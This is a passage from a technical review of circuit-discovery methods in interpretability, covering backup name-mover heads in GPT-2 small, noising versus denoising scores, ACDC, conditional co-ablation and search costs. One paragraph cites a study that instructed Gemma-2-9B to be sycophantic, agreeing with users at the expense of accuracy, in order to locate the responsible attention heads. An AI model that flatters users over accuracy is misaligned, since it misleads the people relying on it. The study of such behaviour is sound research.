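| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Affect the output more once the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues checked whether the name mover heads copy names in general by calculating what each head would write if it attended entirely to one name. In more than 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens whose scores the head raised most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

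The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for the position of its first mention. Wang and colleagues altered the signals separately, and the position signal evidently mattered more. Replacing the repeated name with a random one lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, while reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, so the model gave "John" the higher logit.

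These heads depend on one another in sequence. An S-inhibition head has little to pass on unless earlier heads detect the repeated name, and its signal helps only if a later head copies a name. The name movers, by contrast, all do the same job at the end of the chain.

### How the backup heads came to light

Wang and colleagues noticed that each class had several heads with similar roles. To check whether they had missed any, they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference hardly fell, so they searched again for direct effects in the ablated model and found that the main contributors were now heads that had contributed only slightly before.

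The backup name movers are the eight heads that passed a 2% threshold in this second search and belonged to no other class. Wang and colleagues call the choice arbitrary. The heads have little in common apart from how they were chosen. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave like name movers, while 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 mostly copies "John", the wrong answer, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively.

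When Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs during the same ablation caused a further loss of 0.57, so their response preserves part of the answer. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

Even the 26 heads are probably not the complete set. Wang and colleagues compared the 26-head circuit with a smaller one that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the earlier heads. The smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, whereas the 26-head circuit's fell short by 0.46. Adding the backups and the other omitted heads therefore made the circuit slightly worse by the usual standard, which is how closely it reproduces the model's performance.

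They therefore also tested completeness. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, removing some heads *K* from both the circuit and the full model should leave the two with similar performance:

incompleteness = |LD(circuit without *K*) − LD(model without *K*)|

The smaller circuit failed this test easily. If *K* is the name movers, the full model still has its backups but the smaller circuit has none. The 26-head circuit did well when Wang and colleagues chose *K* at random or removed whole classes. But when they built *K* head by head to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has explained them.

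To show that each head belonged in the circuit, they also had to ablate other heads first. For each head, they looked for a set of others whose removal would reveal its effect. With that set removed, ablating the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in every case.

### What a noising score contains

Vaidyanathan and colleagues (June 2026) explain why noising and denoising give the same head different scores. Both scores come from the same four runs, which combine a clean or corrupted prompt with the head's clean or corrupted output:

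noising score = LD(clean prompt, clean head) − LD(clean prompt, corrupted head)

denoising score = LD(corrupted prompt, clean head) − LD(corrupted prompt, corrupted head)

The difference between these scores is the interaction between the head and everything that reaches later layers by another route. In the terms of causal mediation analysis, the noising score is the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising score is the pure indirect effect (PIE), so

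NIE = PIE + INT

For name mover 9.9, this is 0.294 = 2.575 − 2.281. The interaction is negative because the head matters less when the rest of the model is intact. (The interaction between P and Q subtracts in the opposite order, so redundancy gives it a positive sign.)

They also prove a limit on its size:

|INT| ≤ change in the head's output × change in what bypasses the head × greatest curvature of the later computation

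The two changes are the distances between the clean and corrupted values. Curvature measures how far the later layers depart from a straight-line response. If the later layers only added up their inputs, the curvature would be zero, and noising and denoising would give the same score. Real transformers have softmax, normalisation and MLPs, which are all curved. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved a head's output gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

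The limit suggests that noising and denoising should agree better when the two prompts are more alike. They ranked all the heads by each score and calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings:

| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap roles | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
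| Choosing a later year | The starting year changes | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | The starting year changes | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the last two cases, one ranking gives almost no information about the other. Using similar prompts reduces the disagreement, but it can also hide part of the circuit. For example, when the two names are swapped, "John" becomes "Mary" everywhere, and some name is still repeated. A noising search on these prompts ranks none of the four induction heads in its top 26, yet one of them, head 5.5, ranks second when three unrelated names replace the originals.

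Artificial test cases can also make the problem look smaller than it is. Researchers often test search methods on transformers compiled from known programs, and in 99 of the 129 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined, every interaction was practically zero. A method could do very well on these models and still miss backup heads in a trained model.

### Removing the interaction causes other misses

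Since the interaction lowers the scores of the name movers, it might seem better to leave it out and rank heads by denoising. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this misses a different part of the circuit. These are some of their results, with ranks out of 144:

| Head | Class | Denoising score (rank) | Noising score (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
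| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |

Noising makes name mover 9.6 look like one of the three most harmful heads in the model. Denoising ranks it as the second most helpful, but shows almost no effect for the heads that detect the repeated name. All nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads are in the top 26 under noising, but only one of them, 5.5, is in the top 26 under denoising. This is because denoising restores just one head at a time in a prompt without a repeated name, so the other heads that handle the repeat stay corrupted.

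Interactions can therefore also inflate a score. Almost all of head 8.6's noising score comes from interaction. That score correctly measures what the model loses without the head, but not what the head could do alone. Scores like this also can't be added up. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of the nine earlier heads, ablating both causes a smaller loss than the sum of the two separate losses, by up to 0.503 logits. The heads work in sequence, so once one is ablated, ablating the other does less further harm.

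The scores are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the spread of the denoising score across prompts is larger than its average, so a head may rank differently on a particular prompt.

A head's interaction with the whole model also doesn't identify its partners. For three of the four backups that resemble name movers, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, removing the name movers changes the effect of ablation by less than 0.02, even though all four have negative interactions, which would suggest a larger increase. Head 10.2 has only a small interaction with the whole model, but its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are missing. Head 11.2's effect goes from −0.36 to 0.24, so it switches from hurting the task to helping it. Together, 10.2 and 11.2 account for about four-fifths of the total growth across the eight backups.

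This result doesn't conflict with the rise in the backups' direct contribution that Gong and colleagues found, because they measured what the eight heads write to the output, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured what the model loses without each one. But the result does suggest that several of the "backups" share the work even when no other head has failed.

Positive interactions also occur between whole MLP layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

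Something similar happens with single neurons. In three of the four models that Ahmad and colleagues tested on true-or-false statements, two core neurons carry much of the signal for the verdict. Weakening that signal in both neurons changed the later neurons' contributions by more than the sum of the changes from weakening it in each one separately, at least when the intervention was mild. When only one core neuron was weakened, the other still carried part of the signal.

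### When ablating more does less

A larger ablation can do less damage than a smaller one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their values from a prompt containing three unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they did the same for all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompts.

The difference comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. Ablating these heads while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so together they help. When the circuit is also ablated, removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they must have been pushing the output towards the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

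Only attention moves information between tokens, so once every head has its value from the other prompt, nothing about Mary or John reaches the last position, and the model has no basis for favouring either name. Ablating only the circuit leaves the model favouring "John", which scores worse than having no preference, even though more of the network is still working.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found joint effects smaller than the sum in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, to agree with people out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Then they zeroed attention heads and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using a quantity called KL divergence. They compared the joint effect with the sum of the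 separate effects:

| Ablated together | Joint effect ÷ sum of separate effects |
|---|---|
| Six highest-priority heads | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Ten highest-priority heads | 0.96 to 1.48 |
| Heads 22.3 and 22.9 (warmth) | 1.74 |
| Heads 22.10 and 22.11 (warmth) | 0.235 |

The ranges cover the three kinds of agreement. Jain and colleagues call the heads with low ratios redundant and suggest that they compensate for one another, but a low ratio better fits a chain of heads or a group whose effects partly cancel. If each head could replace the others, ablating them separately would do little and ablating them together would do a lot, so the ratio would be above 1. Ablating 22.10 and 22.11 together changed the output less than ablating 22.11 alone, which suggests cancellation.

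These ratios are hard to interpret because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits when the change is small. Suppose two heads don't interact and each shifts the logits by the same small amount in the same direction. Ablating both doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence, which gives a ratio of 2. If the shifts point in opposite directions, they cancel and the ratio is close to 0. A ratio above or below 1 therefore doesn't prove that the heads interact, and a measure such as the logit difference would be a better test.

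The study shows that scores for single heads can be a poor guide to a group's joint effect. The sum of the six separate effects overstated their joint effect by a factor of four to six. Even removing all ten heads together had only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer's output, so most of the computation lies outside the set the ranking selected.

### Work spread over several layers

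Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a behaviour that depends on several neighbouring layers. Their model, Laya, has 421 million parameters and chooses between options, each with a name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, their fine-tuned version of Laya still chose the option with the right name on 66.9% of 320 questions.

Laya reads each option's score from a special marker token. To find out where the names influence the score, Khan and colleagues stopped the markers from attending to the names in some of the model's 28 layers. Blocking this attention in layers 16 to 19 lowered the rate to 15.0%. Accuracy on the ordinary questions barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%.

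Khan and colleagues also blocked one layer at a time. Blocking layer 16 alone lowered the rate by 41.2 percentage points, to about 26%, and only three other layers lowered it by five points or more. They conclude that the model reads the names redundantly across several layers. Testing single layers alone would have found layer 16, but it wouldn't have shown how far the behaviour can be reduced. The gap between blocking one layer and blocking four is weaker evidence of interaction than the IOI results, because it could also arise if the layers' contributions just added together.

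Testing single heads was less informative, since ablating any one head lowered the rate by at most 8.8 points. On question types not used to rank the heads, ablating the top ten lowered the rate only from 75.0% to 66.9%, whereas blocking attention to the names in layers 14 to 17 lowered it to 19.4%. Ablating the top 80 heads lowered it to 29.4%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 41.9%. The results differ partly because ablating a head removes everything it does, while blocking attention removes only the link from markers to names.

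### Do the most important components still rank high?

A defender of single-component tests can accept all this and still argue that it seldom changes which components rank highest, because a few components matter far more than the rest. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair of single heads is usually partial. If the leading head contributes 5.0 and the next 0.5, and self-repair restores 70% of the leading head's contribution, the leading head still scores 1.5, three times the next head's 0.5. A sweep would underestimate the leading head but still find it.

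This is a good argument where one component dominates, as in the Qwen models where ablating a single head removed most of the logit difference on IOI. If later layers restore a share *r* of the leading component's contribution and none of the runner-up's, ablating the leader still has the larger effect only if its contribution is more than 1/(1 − *r*) times as large. The contribution must be more than about 3.3 times as large if later layers restore 70% of it, and more than 10 times as large if they restore 90%.

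The name movers in GPT-2 small don't have such a lead. Head 9.9 has the largest denoising score, more than twice that of the next head, but it ranks twelfth by noising. In the Hydra experiment, repair tended to be larger on prompts where a layer's direct effect was larger, so the scores of the contributions that should stand out most can be reduced the most.

Importance can be spread across many components. In Laya, the ten heads with the largest effects on the use of names account for 29% of the summed positive effect of all heads, and the top twenty for 44%. A researcher who stopped at the top ten would miss most of the effect even if every score were correct.

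Even where a few components dominate, the reply applies only to those that are active in the intact model. It can explain why a sweep might find P, but Q scores zero no matter how much higher P scores than the others. Head 11.2 is a real example. It ranks 142nd of 144 under denoising and 141st under noising, so a search for helpful heads would reject it under either method. Yet it supports the right answer once the name movers are removed.

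## How does measuring again after each removal find the rest?

To find heads like 11.2, which help only after others are gone, researchers can put the single-component sweep in a loop:

1. Ablate each component separately and record how far the logit difference falls.
2. Add the component with the largest effect to the located set and leave it ablated.
3. Score all the remaining components again in the damaged model.
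4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the largest remaining effect is below a threshold chosen in advance.

The loop is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step and never reverses a choice. Wang and colleagues did one round by hand when they ablated the three name movers together, searched again and found the eight backups.

In the previous section's example, ablating component P alone lowers the logit difference by 0.3 and ablating Q alone doesn't change it, but ablating Q after P lowers it by another 2.7. With a threshold of 0.2, the loop removes P and then Q. With a threshold of 0.5, it removes neither, although together they account for the whole logit difference of 3.0. Remeasuring can't help until the researcher has picked a first component to remove, and self-repair lowers the scores of the best components to start with.

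### The order of removal changes the set

Now let P and Q both depend on an earlier component, E. P writes 3.0 if E is working. Q writes 2.7 if E is working and P's output is missing. The scores in each round depend on what the researcher has already ablated:

| Already ablated | Effect of E | Effect of P | Effect of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| E | – | 0 | 0 |
| P | 2.7 | – | 2.7 |
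| P and E | – | – | 0 |
| P and Q | 0 | – | – |

With a threshold of 0.5, the loop removes E first. P and Q then have no usable input, so both score zero and the search stops with E alone. If a researcher already suspects P and ablates it first, E and Q tie in the next round, and the search ends with either P and E or P and Q. Ablating any of these sets switches the behaviour off, but none contains all three components.

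Remeasuring reveals components that can replace each other, but it hides components that work in sequence. The IOI circuit has both kinds. Someone who wants a complete list should therefore keep the scores from every round, including the first, when the model is intact, and repeat the search from several starting points.

Later rounds also test a model that resembles the original less and less. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the other 118 heads changed from supporting the right answer to opposing it. A head that scores high in round ten may matter only in a model with nine heads missing, not in the intact model that people use. If the search removes an irrelevant head early, that head stays missing in every later round.

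### ACDC prunes in the opposite direction

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated a loop that deletes whatever the model can do without and keeps the rest. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), tests edges, each of which carries one component's output into the input of a later one. It starts at the model's output and works back towards the input:

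1. Replace what one edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much further this moves the output from the intact model's output.
3. Delete the edge permanently if the increase is below a threshold τ, and otherwise restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge with all earlier deletions still in place.

With *D* for the KL divergence between two sets of output probabilities, averaged over prompts, ACDC deletes an edge if

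*D*(model, circuit without the edge) − *D*(model, current circuit) < τ

Because of step 4, ACDC measures every edge in an already damaged model. The run ends when ACDC has tested every edge, so it needs no separate stopping rule. The threshold τ determines how many edges ACDC keeps.

On a task where GPT-2 small has to choose a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On IOI, one run found nine heads, all in the 26-head circuit. A much lower threshold also found the negative name movers and several heads that nobody had assigned to the circuit. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, ACDC didn't find the negative heads at any threshold. This makes sense, because deleting a head that works against the right answer raises the logit difference.

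The order of testing matters here too. With a threshold of 0.5, the pruning rule can keep different sets of the three components above. If the search tests Q first, it deletes Q and keeps P and E. If it tests P first, it deletes P, because that lowers performance by only 0.3, and keeps Q and E. This second circuit contains the backup, Q, but not P, which performs the task in the intact model.

Conmy and colleagues normally tested later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. On a repeated-text task in a two-layer model, they got better circuits by testing the lower-numbered heads first. Head numbers are arbitrary, so a circuit that depends on them partly reflects the search order.

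The choice of goal can add to this problem. If the goal is to match the intact model's logit difference, the search keeps a helpful component when the partly pruned model is below that value, but may delete the same component when the pruned model is above it. In one run of an early version, the partly pruned model's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0.

### Searching by noising and denoising together

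Chen and colleagues group the methods that followed into three families. The first consists of greedy searches like ACDC. The second estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, without removing anything. The third, which includes Edge Pruning, trains an adjustable mask over all the edges at once, so there is no order of removal. However, the result can depend on the mask's starting values.

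Chen and colleagues use a one-layer model to show why all three miss redundant components. Two heads each output 1, and a later function computes

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − sum of the two heads)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output is 1 if either head is working and 0 if neither is. With both working, the sum is 2, and a small change in either head has no effect, so a gradient estimate gives both a score of zero. ACDC and Edge Pruning each keep one head and drop the other.

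To combine noising and denoising in ACDC, they change the rule for deleting an edge to

increase in *D* in the clean run + increase in *D* in the corrupted run < τ

The method now keeps an edge if its combined importance across the two runs is high enough. For Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues train a separate mask for each direction and average the masks, because training a single mask on both goals can make the gradients interfere with each other.

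They then ran the searches with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the combined search reduced this number by about 22 with ACDC and about 90 with Edge Pruning. The gradient method was already consistent, so its number fell by only about 5. On all three tasks they tried, deleting a circuit found by the combined search did more damage than deleting one of the same size found by noising alone.

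The redundant edges the combined ACDC search found on IOI mostly connect heads of the same class to one receiver, such as several induction heads feeding the same S-inhibition head. Edges in AND arrangements mostly come from heads of different classes, as when an induction head needs both a previous token head and a duplicate token head. This fits what researchers already knew about the circuit. The proportions of the three arrangements are less informative, because ACDC finds nearly equal numbers of each while Edge Pruning finds mostly ADDER edges in the same model.

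A combined circuit run on its own reproduces the model's output about as well as a circuit found by noising. Chen and colleagues therefore concede that their circuits are hard to directly show to be better, and they see their contribution as mainly theoretical.

### Conditional co-ablation

To find dormant backups like Q, which the combined search can still miss, Gong and colleagues remove a known part of the circuit and measure which heads become more important. The researcher has to supply that part, the primary set *S*. The method then works as follows:

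1. Run the intact model and store its logits and probabilities.
2. Ablate each candidate head *u* separately and record how every logit changes.
3. Ablate all of *S* together and store the new logits.
4. With *S* still ablated, ablate each candidate again and record how every logit changes from the values in step 3.
5. Convert each set of changes into a single size, and subtract the size from step 2 from the size in step 4.
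6. Rank the candidates by the result.

The score is therefore

growth of *u* = size(effect of *u* with *S* ablated) − size(effect of *u* in the intact model)

To calculate the size, let *v*ᵢ be the change in token *i*'s logit and *p*ᵢ the probability that the intact model gives to that token. With *v̄* for the average change, weighted by these probabilities,

size(*v*) = Σ *p*ᵢ (*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)², averaged over prompts

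This is a weighted variance in which changes to likely tokens count for more. It is zero if every logit moves by the same amount, since that wouldn't affect the probabilities. The researcher doesn't have to specify a right answer. But the size has no sign, so a head also scores high if it does more harm after the removal.

The proof that an intact model can hide a backup uses a simple formula. Let *q* be 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal, and let *b* be the backup's activation, which is normally 1 and becomes 0 when the researcher ablates it. The logits are

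logits = base + [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*] × *w*

where *w* is the pattern of logit changes that produces the behaviour. While *q* is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever *b* is. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and the derivative with respect to *b*, which is 1 − *q*, is zero. An irrelevant component with an activation of 1 would have exactly the same record. Once *q* is 0, the bracket equals *b*, and ablating the backup removes the whole behaviour.

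Gong and colleagues also prove that the change in a head's effect on the logits between the first and second measurements equals the sum of all its interactions with members of the primary set. With three name movers, the sum includes three pairwise interactions between the head and a single name mover, three interactions that involve the head and two name movers, and one that involves the head and all three. The method measures only the sum, so it can't show which name mover a head backs up, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel. In the IOI circuit, the pairwise interactions seem to contain most of the information, since a version of the method that added up only those ranked the known backups almost as well.

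### Does it recover the known backups?

Gong and colleagues took the three name movers as given and ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small. They scored the ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't one. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. AtP\*, a gradient method, reached 0.665, the best score among methods that attribute importance to heads in the intact model.

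A high AUC doesn't mean that the top of the list is clean. Only four of the eight known backups were among the first eight heads, and about six were among the first twenty. Gong and colleagues therefore put each method's top eight heads through two further tests:

| How the heads are ranked | AUC | Known backups in top eight | Loss when frozen | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
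| Effect after removal ÷ effect before | 0.984 | 5.75 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Effect after removal only | 0.758 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | 0.93 | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 |
| AtP\* in the intact model | 0.665 | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| Random choice | – | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The values are averages over four sets of prompts, so the counts needn't be whole numbers.

In the freezing test, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers but held the chosen heads at their normal outputs, so those heads couldn't respond. The 0.90 in the first row is the further fall in the logit difference that this caused, compared with 0.57 for freezing the eight known backups. Freezing the heads chosen by AtP\* caused a further fall of 1.36, though none of them are known backups, so a large fall doesn't show that the frozen heads are backups.

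Incompleteness is the difference between how much the full model and a circuit lose when the name movers are removed. For a circuit with no backups added, it was 0.47 logits. Adding the eight heads with the largest growth reduced it to 0.24, below the documented circuit's 0.30. Adding the heads with the largest effect after removal reduced it even more, although only one of them is a known backup. Low incompleteness therefore does not show that the added heads are backups.

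Gong and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing the name movers together with each method's eight heads, and comparing the result with removing the name movers and the known backups. For conditional co-ablation, the logit difference was off by 0.99 on average. They call this a close match, but random heads were off by 1.24, and removing the name movers and known backups together lowered the logit difference by only 1.30. Conditional co-ablation matched the whole output distribution more closely, with a divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random heads.

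The strongest evidence for the method is that it fails when given the wrong primary set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they moved the output. The AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, when these groups replaced the name movers. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general. Normalisation doesn't explain the result either, because holding it fixed raised the AUC to 0.983.

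The method works better when the primary set is missing heads than when it includes irrelevant ones. Supplying only one of the three name movers gave an AUC of 0.94. Adding one irrelevant head to all three lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. This matters for the greedy loop, which uses the heads located in one round as the primary set for the next, because half of this method's top eight heads were not known backups.

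Co-activation, which ranks heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers, reached 0.93 without any ablation. Simply ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name gave 0.96. So the real backups can be detected in the intact model, at least by someone who already knows the primary heads or the task.

### Weaker results on other circuits

Researchers have labelled backups only for IOI in GPT-2 small, so Gong and colleagues had to measure repair directly elsewhere. They ablated a primary set, froze one other head at its normal output and recorded how much further performance fell. They did this for four kinds of primary head in GPT-2 small, using three forms of prompt for each kind, and compared the results with growth scores from separate prompts.

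The average rank correlation was 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201). It was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, so the relationship is probably real, but it is far too weak to identify the heads that repair. The correlation averaged about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads and 0.03 for duplicate token heads.

They also tested eight models from other families on repeated random tokens, using the four strongest induction heads as the primary set. For each method, they removed these four heads along with the method's ten best, then divided the damage by the damage when ten random heads replaced the method's ten. Conditional co-ablation beat random choice in every model and averaged 6.70 times the random damage. AtP\*, which needs no primary set, averaged 6.86 times. Ordinary single-head ablation averaged 4.20 times but beat conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models. Any heads whose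 removal does damage score well on this test, so it can't show whether a method found backups or heads that matter even when the primary set is intact.

The need to supply *S* is a limitation of a different kind, because self-repair can hide the primary heads as well.

### Proposing a group and then ablating it

Co-activation can also suggest groups of heads without a primary set. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) tested whether the model depends on groups found this way. For each prompt, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any token, and marked the head as focused if that weight was above the head's median. Xu then split the heads into groups using a statistical model of which ones tend to be focused together.

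Xu's closure test ablates a whole group and compares the damage with that from five random groups of the same size. These are the changes in loss, where a positive number means worse predictions:

| Model | Text | Heads in group | Change in loss | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B | Natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMo 1B | Repeated patterns | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
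| Pythia 1B | Repeated patterns | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Natural, where the group was found | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Natural, elsewhere | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

Remeasuring worked most clearly for OLMo on natural text, where ablating ten heads also cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%. The results on repeated patterns are weaker evidence, because intact OLMo completed only 1% of the patterns correctly, which left hardly any behaviour to remove, and Xu calls the 25-head group in Pythia too diffuse to count as a circuit.

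OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs. Clustering the heads over all the prompts together produced no groups that matched known types of head, so Xu sorted the prompts by the experts they used before clustering. One subset then gave groups that matched known types better than groups from ten random divisions of the prompts. But ablating the chosen group improved the model's predictions, and did so more on prompts outside the subset. The heads tended to be active together, but the model didn't rely on them as a circuit.

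In Pythia on natural text, the loss barely changed, while the correct token's logit fell by 3.0. Since the loss depends on that logit relative to all the others, the competing logits must have fallen by about as much. Xu takes the result as a sign that later layers restored much of the output, and recommends the correct token's logit as the main measure. A uniform fall in all logits is a simpler explanation and requires no repair. The drop in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the heads matter, and a uniform fall would not have affected a logit difference.

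Ablating a group together avoids the weakness of single-component tests only if the group contains all the components that can replace one another. A backup outside the group may compensate and make the group look unimportant. Passing the test therefore shows that a group matters, but the group may be incomplete, and a group that fails may still matter. Small differences are also hard to interpret with only five random groups for comparison.

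### When should the search stop?

Stopping when no remaining component has a large effect is risky, because a pair like P and Q can end the search before it removes anything. It is no safer to stop when the behaviour disappears, because removing E alone makes it disappear.

Greater damage does not mean a more complete set either. Chen and colleagues measure completeness by deleting a circuit and seeing how badly the model then performs. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing the name movers and the known backups left accuracy on IOI at 71.4%. Removing the top eight AtP\* heads instead of the backups left it at 18.0%, although those eight heads included no known backup.

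A better rule uses the completeness test that Wang and colleagues devised for IOI. After each round, the researcher removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model, and continues the search if the two then perform differently. Suppose the circuit so far consists of E and P. Removing P leaves the circuit with a logit difference of 0 and the full model with 2.7, so the circuit is missing at least one component. Adding Q to the circuit closes the gap.

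But it closes only for that choice of *K*. Suppose there is also a component R that becomes active only when both P and Q are gone. The researcher would have to remove P and Q together to find it. A circuit as large as the one for IOI has too many subsets to check them all. The IOI circuit passed the test on random subsets, but a greedy search then found subsets on which it failed. Gong and colleagues report the fall from 0.47 to 0.24 for one subset, the three name movers.

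Averages can also hide gaps. Gong and colleagues average each loss over the prompts before comparing the circuit with the model, so a circuit that loses too much on some prompts and too little on others can still get a good score. A backup that works only on a kind of prompt missing from the test will not affect the result. A completeness test can therefore support stopping only for the removals, prompts and kind of ablation that the researcher tried. The most useful removals to try are those found by searching for the largest gap between the circuit and the model.

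## What does exhaustive remeasurement cost, and when do shortcuts work?

Ablating every possible subset of a model's components would reveal every backup, because the subsets include every group of components that can replace one another. Real models have far too many subsets to test, so practical searches measure a tiny fraction of them and rely on assumptions about the rest.

Call one pass of the ablated model over a fixed set of prompts a run. For *N* components, a single sweep takes *N* runs. The greedy loop sweeps again after each removal, so *k* rounds take slightly fewer than *N* × *k* runs. Testing every pair takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 runs, and testing every subset takes 2 to the power *N*. The table compares GPT-2 small with a model of 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, the size of the largest Chinchilla model:

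| Search | 144 heads | 5,120 heads |
|---|---|---|
| One sweep | 144 | 5,120 |
| Ten greedy rounds | 1,395 | 51,155 |
| All pairs | 10,296 | 13,104,640 |
| All triples | 487,344 | About 22.4 billion |
| All subsets | About 2 × 10^43 | About 2 × 10^1541 |

Gong and colleagues completed 144 runs in 2.9 seconds on GPT-2 small. At that speed, testing all pairs would take about three and a half minutes, all triples under three hours, and all groups of four about four days. Testing every subset would take about 10^34 years. Testing every pair is practical in GPT-2 small, but in the larger model it would take five months even at one second per run.

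Conditional co-ablation takes far fewer runs than a search through pairs because it removes the whole primary set at once. It needs two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, or 284 runs for the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small.

Models have far more neurons than heads. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, which form about 679 million pairs. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts each neuron separately at each token position, because the same neuron can matter at one position and not at another. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion such units, so even ablating them one at a time is infeasible.

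These counts apply to one behaviour in one version of a model. Studying ten behaviours in five versions multiplies them by 50, which turns the 5,120 runs of a single sweep into 256,000. Each run also takes longer when it covers more prompts.

### Reusing unchanged layers

Ablating a head in layer 60 changes nothing in layers 1 to 59, so a researcher can store the residual stream from the intact run and restart the model at the ablated layer. Averaged over all layers, the model then runs (*L* + 1)/2 of its *L* layers, or 40.5 of 80. After removing the primary set, the researcher can make the same saving by storing the stream from a run with that set ablated. For pairs, the researcher can store the run with the earlier head ablated and restart at the later head, which leaves about a third of the work.

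A twofold or threefold saving makes a sweep more convenient but hardly helps with 22 billion triples. The saving also shrinks when the model has to write a long answer, because once an ablation changes one word, the model must process different text from there on and the stored values no longer apply.

### Ablating random groups

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, look for the heads behind a skill without testing any head alone. Compressed sensing is a technique from signal processing that reconstructs a long list of numbers from a few measurements, provided that nearly all the numbers are zero. Here the list contains each head's effect on accuracy. The method works as follows:

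1. Draw *M* random groups of heads, with each head in about the same number of groups.
2. For each group, set the outputs of its heads to zero and measure the model's accuracy on about 100 problems.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the accuracy from which heads were missing.
4. Select the *k* heads with the most negative coefficients.

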